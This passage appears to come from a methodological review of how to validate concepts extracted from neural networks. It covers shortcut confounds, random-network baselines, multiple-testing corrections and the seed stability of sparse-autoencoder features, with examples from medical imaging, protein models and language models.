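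In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained standard image networks on knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans on the ranking score that D'Amour and colleagues used for eye disease; guessing would score 0.5. Hill and colleagues linked the results to several confounding and hidden variables in the images, and found that they could not simply remove the relevant features by preprocessing the images.

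The control also sets a higher baseline than chance. A network that predicts a newly proposed bone disease from these X-rays with a score of 0.73 has done no better than one that predicts beer drinking. Shuffling the disease labels at random would not reveal this, because it breaks their link to the confounders as well as to the disease, so the network would score about 0.5 however serious the confounding was. An implausible target such as beer drinking is still linked to the patient's age, sex and clinic.

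Men and women have different knees and, on average, different drinking habits, so a network could predict beer drinking from real anatomy rather than from a flaw in the images. The prediction would still be poor evidence that beer affects the knee. If the control finds nothing, that is only partly reassuring, because the disease may be associated with a confounder unrelated to beer.

### Unfamiliar features

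Beer drinking makes a good control because nobody expects to find it in a knee X-ray. But rejecting every surprising result on those grounds would rule out discovering new concepts, which are unfamiliar by definition. The strongest evidence that networks use real patterns people cannot see comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person notices no difference but a network changes its answer. Many researchers took them as proof that networks respond to meaningless noise.

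Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the noise is informative. They call a feature f useful if it is correlated with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1:

average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each input. Useful features that are not robust would explain adversarial examples, because a tiny change can reverse them without affecting the features people rely on.

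To test this, the researchers slightly altered photographs of ten kinds of object until a trained network mistook each one for another kind, chosen at random. They then labelled each photograph with the mistaken answer, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, almost all the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, every dog received the same wrong label, every cat received another, and so on, so anything visible to a person would teach the new network a consistently wrong answer. It still classified 43.7% correctly. Only the slight alterations could have taught it the correct answers, so the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs and go with the right kind of object.

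However, the unaltered photographs came from the same collection as the altered ones. The result rules out noise found only in the training pictures, but the patterns could still depend on how people took, selected and resized the photographs in that collection. They could therefore be shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' classification.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that some patterns that predict well are artefacts, rather than errors or properties of the objects. These artefacts arise when a real pattern in the data interacts with the way the network processes it. He compares them to lens flare, the bright spots that appear in a photograph taken towards the sun. The spots aren't objects in the scene, but they result from sunlight passing through the lens, so someone who understands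 this can use them to work out where the sun was. Buckner concludes that researchers would lose information if they discarded all such patterns and make mistakes if they took them at face value.

Hospital signatures are a good example of features that predict well but are still spurious. They accurately show where a slide came from, and because hospitals treat different patients, they also give some indication of how likely a disease is. A hospital could use them if it only wanted to forecast its own caseload. But they are spurious as evidence about the tissue, and they become misleading when a researcher gives the feature a name such as "tumour".

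Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, considers what happens when the unfamiliar pattern is real. He doubts that present networks have concepts in the psychological sense, meaning mental representations that a person can revise and connect with others, and argues that they develop functional concept proxies instead. A proxy functions like a concept across a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside that set. In one of his examples, researchers identified units in an image-generating network that were associated with trees, and switching these units off removed trees from the pictures. The same kind of network also had units that produced greyish-violet smudges in its pictures of bedrooms. Boge takes this as a sign that the network had learned which patterns of pixels occur together but not what a bed is.

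A proxy can fail, as in Clever Hans cases, because it depends on cues that disappear in new conditions. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem, where a network succeeds because it has a proxy for something that holds generally but for which no human has a concept. Scientists would then have accurate predictions without understanding, and the network could not explain what it had found. His evidence from particle physics only partly supports this possibility. Networks there seem to work out useful combinations of simpler measurements by themselves, but physicists already know these combinations and call them "higher level features".

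A Clever Hans and an Actually Smart Hans can look exactly alike on the original tasks. People can't tell them apart by whether they recognise the feature, because a shortcut may look familiar and a sound feature may not. Changing the suspected confounder without changing the subject can reveal the difference. Genomics researchers try to remove known measurement biases before they interpret a model for the same reason.

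Filiot and colleagues' results happen to include such a comparison. Some colon tumours have microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that a molecular test can detect. As de Jong and colleagues note, pathologists struggle to see it on an ordinary stained slide, but foundation models can detect it. If the models relied on scanner and stain signatures to do this, fine-tuning them to be less sensitive to those signatures should have made them worse at it. Instead, all ten improved, with scores rising from between 81 and 90 to between 84 and 93, on a scale where guessing gives 50. This is good evidence that the pattern is in the tissue, though it may not be a direct effect of the repair fault. Such tumours are more common on the right side of the colon, and a model that recognised tissue from that side would also have kept its accuracy. Researchers could check this by comparing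 tumours from the same part of the colon.

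## Can the extraction method find concepts that are not there?

An extraction method can return convincing concepts from a network that has learned nothing. Brain researchers demonstrated a similar problem in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis linked activity at some points in the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs. It had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking neural network methods the same way, by running the whole analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

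In interpretability, the check goes back to Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who applied it to saliency maps in 2018. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most for a network's answer. When the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, some of the maps still looked plausible.

### Choosing what to randomise

A random baseline repeats the analysis with one part randomised and everything else unchanged. The choice of part determines what the comparison can show.

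| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a gap in scores shows |
|---|---|---|
| All the network's weights | The network's design, the inputs, the extraction method and the scoring | Training the network made a difference |
| The weights after the input layer | The same, plus the trained input layer | Training the later layers made a difference |
| The dictionary | The trained network and its activations | Training the dictionary made a difference |
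| The labels | The network, the dictionary and every feature's activations | The features are related to the labels |

When shuffling protein labels, it is better to swap whole sets of annotations between proteins of similar length than to shuffle residue by residue. Neighbouring residues usually share a label, so shuffling them individually would scatter the labels of a 200-residue domain across the whole dataset. A feature that responds to long stretches of sequence could not match the scattered labels, and the baseline would be too easy to beat.

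The figure to report is the trained score minus the random score. A comparison with guessing is not enough, because it credits the network with anything that was already easy to read from the input. Random networks also differ from one another, so a researcher needs several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for the p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do at least as well as the trained one:

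p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The same work tried this on BERT, a language model, with 100 random copies. At every layer of the trained network, linear probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Training may still have added something to the sentiment result, since the probes used only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. But a researcher who compared the sentiment probes only with guessing would have reported a strong result for every layer.

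### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as the originals
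- a similar copy that kept the trained input and output layers
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each feature from examples. It then read passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. On this test, the features of the random networks scored much closer to those of the trained network than to the control, which was near chance. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations showed broadly the same pattern.

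The descriptions could sound impressive even when the feature was simple. Llama's description of one feature in a fully random network was about nouns for people or entities with authority over something. But the feature was responding to the letters "Stark", and its strongest examples were "Starkville", a lighting company called "Stark Raving Solutions", and "Tony Stark".

Heap and colleagues suspected that most features of the random networks were of this simple kind, so they measured how many different words activated each feature. If p₁ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on the first word, p₂ the share on the second and so on, the entropy is

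H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in deeper layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Some features in the trained networks responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions, whereas features in the random networks that responded to more words generally fitted theirs less well. Training made a difference that the average description score did not show.

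Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find anything extra in trained networks. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra. They tested one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing descriptions, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. They also mention earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones.

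The protein results suggest why studies differ on this check. Simon and Zou found no Swiss-Prot matches in a shuffled copy of ESM-2, but hundreds of its features were still strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. A feature that responds to every cysteine is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activation well. Such a feature would probably pass a test of whether some description fits, but it fails a test of whether it matches a particular biological concept. The correlation of 0.72 for Claude's descriptions of features in the trained ESM-2 is hard to interpret without the correlation for a shuffled copy.

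### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

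When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real networks, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, which fits what Lampinen and colleagues suspected, that autoencoders favour whatever varies most. A dictionary can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while most of its directions are wrong.

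With a real network, nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, training could change them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder was random and fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder, with 73,728 features, on the language model Gemma 2.

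| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of a concept classifier using one feature | Score for targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test. The editing test checks whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. In a separate test of descriptions, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the version with a near-random decoder scored 0.88.

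Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on every test. Across two language models and several layers, full training gave significantly better results in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concepts and 20 of 30 for edits. Each comparison used only three seeds, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real. The experiment does show that several of the gaps are small.

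The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still bring a direction much closer to a useful one than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.3. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the concept score from 0.66 to 0.64. Directions that point only roughly the right way can evidently still score well on these tests, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret individual features.

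Gemma itself was trained in every row of the table, so these results concern whether the autoencoder has isolated the concepts. They don't suggest that the concepts are missing from the network. Korznikov and colleagues advise researchers to train all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new autoencoder, repeat the comparison with several seeds, and report the gap on each test separately.

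### Biological labels in a folding model

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) make a comparison of this kind for proteins in *RumiFold*. RumiFold is a general language model that they trained further to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what proteins do. A separate protein model, ESM-C, first converts each residue into a list of numbers, and RumiFold takes these lists as input instead of the bare sequence.

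The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the internal protein representation that RumiFold uses to answer questions, both before and after training RumiFold to predict Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for protein function. They also trained an autoencoder on the ESM-C input. They then searched Swiss-Prot for labels, and labelled a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

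| Source of the features | Features with a label | Active-site concepts with their own feature, of 69 | Binding-site concepts, of 141 | Domain and motif concepts, of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 7 | 17 | 37 |
| RumiFold before function training | 13.6% | 13 | 32 | 50 |
| RumiFold after function training | 13.7% | 19 | 35 | 64 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | – | – | – |

The gap between 13.7% and 1.1% shows that training the dictionary mattered. The baseline is low partly because the rule sets the threshold by what an untrained dictionary can do, so 1.1% is best read as the rate at which random features still pass. If the same rate applied to the trained dictionary, about one in twelve of its labels would be no better than those of random features. The comparison can't show what training did for RumiFold, because it randomises only the dictionary.

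The ESM-C row shows that RumiFold's input already had a higher share of labelled features than RumiFold did, so a biological label on a RumiFold feature isn't evidence that RumiFold computed the concept itself. But the total share is misleading too, because most of the labelled ESM-C features detect protein families, while RumiFold had more features for the particular sites where proteins act. Much of that increase was present before function training, and Lu and colleagues conclude that folding adds these site-level features. Their conclusion would be more convincing if they also trained a baseline autoencoder on a copy of RumiFold that received the same input but had not learned to fold. Extra layers might change which concepts an autoencoder isolates even if those layers had learned nothing about proteins.

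### Millions of possible matches

A search for labels involves far more tests than the salmon study did. Parsan and colleagues compared 20,480 features with 476 concepts, which makes

20,480 × 476 = 9,748,480 pairs.

If an unrelated feature and concept had a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing as a match, about 97 pairs would pass by luck. One of the autoencoders on the large ESM-2 produced 2,461 matching pairs, so about 4% of them would be false. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, about 975 of the matches, or 40%, would be false. The true chance varies between concepts, since a feature is more likely to match an annotation by luck when the annotation is found on a handful of proteins than when it is found on thousands. Lu and colleagues had 9,276 concepts and so about 152 million pairs, which is one reason their stricter rule makes sense.

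The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Each pair then needs a p-value below about 0.000000005, which keeps the chance of any false match to at most 5%. Getting a p-value that small from the formula based on random copies would require about 195 million random networks.

A more practical method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

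p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / 9,748,480

and accepts the first k pairs. If 2,461 pairs pass, the last one needs a p-value of no more than about 1 in 79,000. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and protein features overlap a great deal. Researchers can also run the complete search on a random dictionary and divide its number of matches by the real dictionary's. This gives a direct estimate of the false share, though it may be too high, because a random mixture of real activations sometimes does track a protein family.

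Another safeguard is to confirm matches on a second set of proteins, as Simon and Zou did. If each of the 97 pairs that matched by chance had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching again, the expected number of repeat matches would be about 0.001. That calculation fails if the two sets contain closely related proteins. A feature may respond to a protein family for a reason unrelated to the family's annotation, and it will then match that annotation in both sets. Keeping each family within one set makes the second test more independent. The researcher also has to fix the threshold before looking at the second set.

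The problem is harder to see when a language model writes free-form descriptions of features, because there is no list of concepts and so no number of tests to correct for. Checking a description on new examples still guards against chance matches, but the "Stark" feature would pass that check if its description named only the letters.

### Structure that was already in the input

A match found in a random network need not be false. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model how a random network can preserve structure from its input. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few directions from a table D, with strengths z, plus some noise e. A random layer that multiplies x by a table of weights W gives

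W x = (W D) z + W e

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z the same. If one strength records whether a residue is cysteine, an autoencoder may still be able to recover it after the random layer. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in further experiments a random network made even unstructured noise look more like a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the structure they found came from the text and how much from the random layers.

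A test on place names separates what the input layer contributes from what later layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the second-smallest Pythia model. The probes had an R² of about 0.45 on the input layer alone. This fell to about 0.38 after random later layers, but rose slightly through the trained ones and ended significantly above the random baseline. Most of the geographic information was therefore already available in the input layer. That information was still learned, because the input layer came from the trained model. Measuring the learned part would have required a baseline with a random input layer.

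A random baseline is essential for testing claims about what a model learned. Someone who says that ESM-2 learned to recognise cysteine has to explain why a shuffled copy of the model also has cysteine features. If the claim is about proteins, however, discarding every feature that also appears in a random network would discard some true statements, because the cysteines are in the protein whether or not any network has learned about them.

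The usual reason to believe a new concept is that the network is accurate. But if a random network, which predicts nothing useful, yields the same feature, the trained network's accuracy is not evidence for that feature. Genomics researchers compare trained and random models of DNA for this reason. The feature may still be worth studying, but the evidence for it has to come from the DNA sequences themselves, and a simpler analysis may be enough to find it.

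## Does the concept return when training is repeated?

A feature that beats a random baseline may still owe its existence to chance in a single training run. To find out, researchers repeat the work and look for the feature again. They can repeat three parts of it:

| What the researcher repeats | What stays the same | What the return of a feature rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
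| The extraction, with a new seed | The network and its activations | Chance in the extraction | Chance in training the network |
| The training of the network, then the extraction | The data and the network's design | Chance in the network's initial weights as well | Quirks of this sample of data |
| The sampling of the data, then everything else | The source of the data | Chance in the choice of examples as well | Flaws in how the source collects data |

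If a feature disappears when researchers retrain a network, the cause may be the new autoencoder rather than the new network. They therefore need to know how much the features vary when only the autoencoder changes. Most of the evidence below is about that case, because training an autoencoder takes far less compute than training a large network.

### Matching two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 57 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in the next. Before counting what returns, the researcher has to pair the features up. The usual procedure compares decoder columns, which hold the features' directions:

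1. For every feature a from the first run and every feature b from the second, compute the cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to give each feature exactly one partner, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Count a pair as a match if its similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.
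4. Divide the number of matches by the number of features.

Random directions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one dictionary at random before matching, and no pair reached 0.7. They also found that matched features activate on the same text (median correlation 0.90), whereas a feature and its second-best match do not (0.03 or less). A match is therefore good evidence that a feature has returned, though the lack of one is harder to interpret.

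Suppose that each of two runs finds four features at right angles to one another. The first feature is identical in both runs. The other three differ by the rotation (1/3)[[2, −1, 2], [2, 2, −1], [−1, 2, 2]], which gives these similarities:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| B4 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

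The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1. None of the other features has a partner above 0.67, so only 25% of the features return at a threshold of 0.7. All of them would return at a threshold of 0.65.

Yet the features from both runs span the same space. For example, A2 equals (2 × B2 + 2 × B3 − B4)/3. A linear probe that can use all the features therefore does equally well on either run. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for rotations in general. A test that scores one feature at a time, such as matching features to Swiss-Prot annotations, may give different results for the two runs.

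Sparsity should help settle which run is right if the activations often contain A2 alone. The first run can then rebuild them with one feature, while the second needs three, so training would favour the first. If the three properties usually occur together, both runs need three features, and sparsity does not favour either.

### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They found that 30% of features returned in autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The figure was 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Their rule was stricter than the one above, because a feature's encoder weights also had to match those of the same partner with a similarity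 of at least 0.7.

They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight runs. Many of these features were easy to interpret, so a clear label does not show that a feature would appear in another run. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activation well, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

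Smaller dictionaries are more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* found an average match of 93.3% for a dictionary of just 15 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that returned fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. Repeatability also depends on K, the number of active features. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features returned in both other runs when K was 64 and 56% when K was 128, but only 3% when K was 256. Most features never activated when K was 256, but even among those that did, only about 16% returned.

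Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, partly because they average the similarity over all pairs instead of counting the pairs above a threshold. They report an average of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M. This average can be high even when few features return. In the four-feature example it is 0.75, although only 25% of the features return. But some of the difference is real, since 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionary was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and they had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

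Song and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, two TopK autoencoders must find the same features, apart from order and scale. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most K features, no two such sums may be equal, the reconstruction must be perfect, and the data must be varied enough. Real activations do not meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers ran simulations with known features. When the dictionary had 160 places for 80 true features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but two runs had an average similarity to each other of only 0.77. Both runs had found nearly all the true features but filled the spare places differently, so runs can agree poorly with each other even when they match the true features well.

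### Which features return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured repeatability one feature at a time. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, each with 16,384 features and K = 64. For every feature i in one run, they computed

p_i = (number of other runs with a feature at similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

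A feature counted as stable if p_i was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

The stable features supplied most of the useful information in the reconstruction. To show this, the researchers removed features from it and ran GPT-2 on what was left. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to".

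The unstable features tend to lie in the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked about as well in another. To show how this could happen, the researchers ran a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the learned versions lay in similar subspaces from run to run.

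This is the four-feature example on a larger scale, but the unstable features in GPT-2 spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank. Saying that a concept lies somewhere in so large a region is a much weaker claim than placing it in a three-dimensional subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation shows a possible cause of instability and does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

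Other evidence suggests that combinations of features are more repeatable than single ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output. Combinations of one run's features accounted for 85% of another run's graph, measured by squared size. The figure fell to 47% when the combinations included only features selected for the first run's own graph. The difference came from features that had narrowly missed selection.

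Repeating the extraction can also reveal a problem that automatic descriptions do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, some features still received high-scoring descriptions, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia. But the share of stable features was far lower than with the trained GPT-2.

### Making features more repeatable

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Paulo and Belrose found that older types with a penalty on feature activations were more repeatable than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues put numbers on the difference for GPT-2:

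| Type of autoencoder | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most repeatable type reconstructs the activations least well, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out whatever is hard to learn consistently. Training for longer helps TopK only up to a point. With ten times as much data as in the table, about 8% of features were still unstable.

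Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by pooling the features from many runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from those that returned most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires several runs, but researchers with only one can still estimate which features would return. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six statistics from a single run, and it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was the similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours returned more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

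Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried changing the training objective. Many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, and a penalty on large weights gives training a reason to prefer some of them:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(|W_e|² + |W_d|²)

Here |W_e|² and |W_d|² are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments the decoder columns had a fixed length, so the penalty affected only the encoder. A feature counted as live if its encoder and decoder directions were at least slightly aligned. With the penalty, the share of live features on Pythia-70M that returned across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

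The number of repeatable features rose less sharply, from under 330 to about 600, because the penalty left only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features live at K = 40. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but they have not compared the two.

They also tested steering, which means pushing the network's activations along a feature's direction to change the text it writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. However, they could test only features with a valid description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8.0%.

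Ordinary training can also reproduce many more features than it did in this comparison. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64% of their features returned at a similar depth in the same model. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half the size, and the length of training may matter as well. Of the features they could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after training on 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

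### Retraining the network

When the network itself is retrained, researchers can compare activations on the same inputs, but not decoder columns directly, because two networks do not share a coordinate system. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared activations across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs, but those neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar share, 5.7%, and removing these neurons disturbed the model's predictions far more than removing the others. Because single neurons often respond to several properties, the properties may return even when most neurons do not.

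The alternative is to align the networks first. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and at most layers its reconstruction was worse than using the average activation for every input. McCann then computed the single rotation that best aligned one network's activations with the other's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

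McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates. But good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the same, because in a smaller network McCann studied, an autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Individual features in Pythia matched less well. After the rotation, a feature's activations in two copies had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

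McCann's results also suggest that matches can be misleading. At the middle layers, at least 99% of decoder columns had a match above 0.5 before any rotation, even though the networks' coordinates were unrelated. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same initial weights and changed little during training. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar risk with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. All its autoencoders started from the same seed, which probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

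Researchers with only one published set of weights can repeat the extraction but not the training. *PolyPythias* (2025) makes retraining tests possible for small language models by providing models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, with different data orders. The different orders matter because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each gave all their autoencoders the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues expect this to make features easier to match, so the published figures may be too high. None of the three teams drew a new sample of data, which for proteins would require resampling whole families.

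### Choosing what has to return

Some claims can hold even if individual features do not return. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders to preserve a network's output without requiring them to reproduce its activations. Different seeds gave quite different features, but the network's output was much the same with either set. Statistics about a whole dictionary can also be repeatable when its features are not. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of features matched between seeds, but removing weights from the network reduced that share in nearly the same way for every pair of seeds.

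Researchers should therefore decide what they are claiming before they choose a test:

| Claim about a protein model | What has to return | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature responds to zinc-binding residues | A feature that activates on the same residues | Match features one to one and compare their activations |
| A group of features jointly represents binding sites | The subspace that the group spans | Compare the subspaces, with random ones of the same size as a baseline |
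| The model can tell binding residues from others | The ability to separate them | Retrain the model and a linear probe, then test on new proteins |

In the four-feature example, three features would fail the first test, but the example would pass the second. A researcher who named A2 "zinc binding" would have to withdraw the claim that the network has a separate unit for zinc, but could still claim that the network represents zinc binding together with two other properties.

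A result that passes any of these tests is stable, but it can still be wrong about the domain. In the two-hospital example, networks trained from different seeds would tend to rely on the hospital's mark, and that rule would work again on a new sample of patients from the same hospitals.

Seed tests may favour shortcuts over unfamiliar biology. In Song and colleagues' results, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common. A feature for a scanner's signature, which appears on every slide it scans, is therefore more likely to return than one for an uncharacterised motif, which may occur in only a handful of proteins. If a feature for a rare motif doesn't return, a biologist can still keep the list of residues on which it activated and check whether a combination of features in other runs picks out the same residues.

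## Does agreement between different models show that a concept is real?

Retraining one design on the same data cannot expose a mistake that every copy shares, so researchers also compare models that differ in design, training data or type of input. They reason that if such models still form similar representations, the most likely common cause is the world their data describe. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) applies this reasoning to scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. After a simple alignment of their representations, a gene's closest match in the other model was the same gene 40% of the time. The paper argues that if both models organise genes similarly, that organisation "almost certainly reflects real biology".

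The strength of this argument depends on how often the models would agree anyway. Agreement multiplies the odds that a concept is real by

P(agreement if the concept is real) / P(agreement if it is an artefact)

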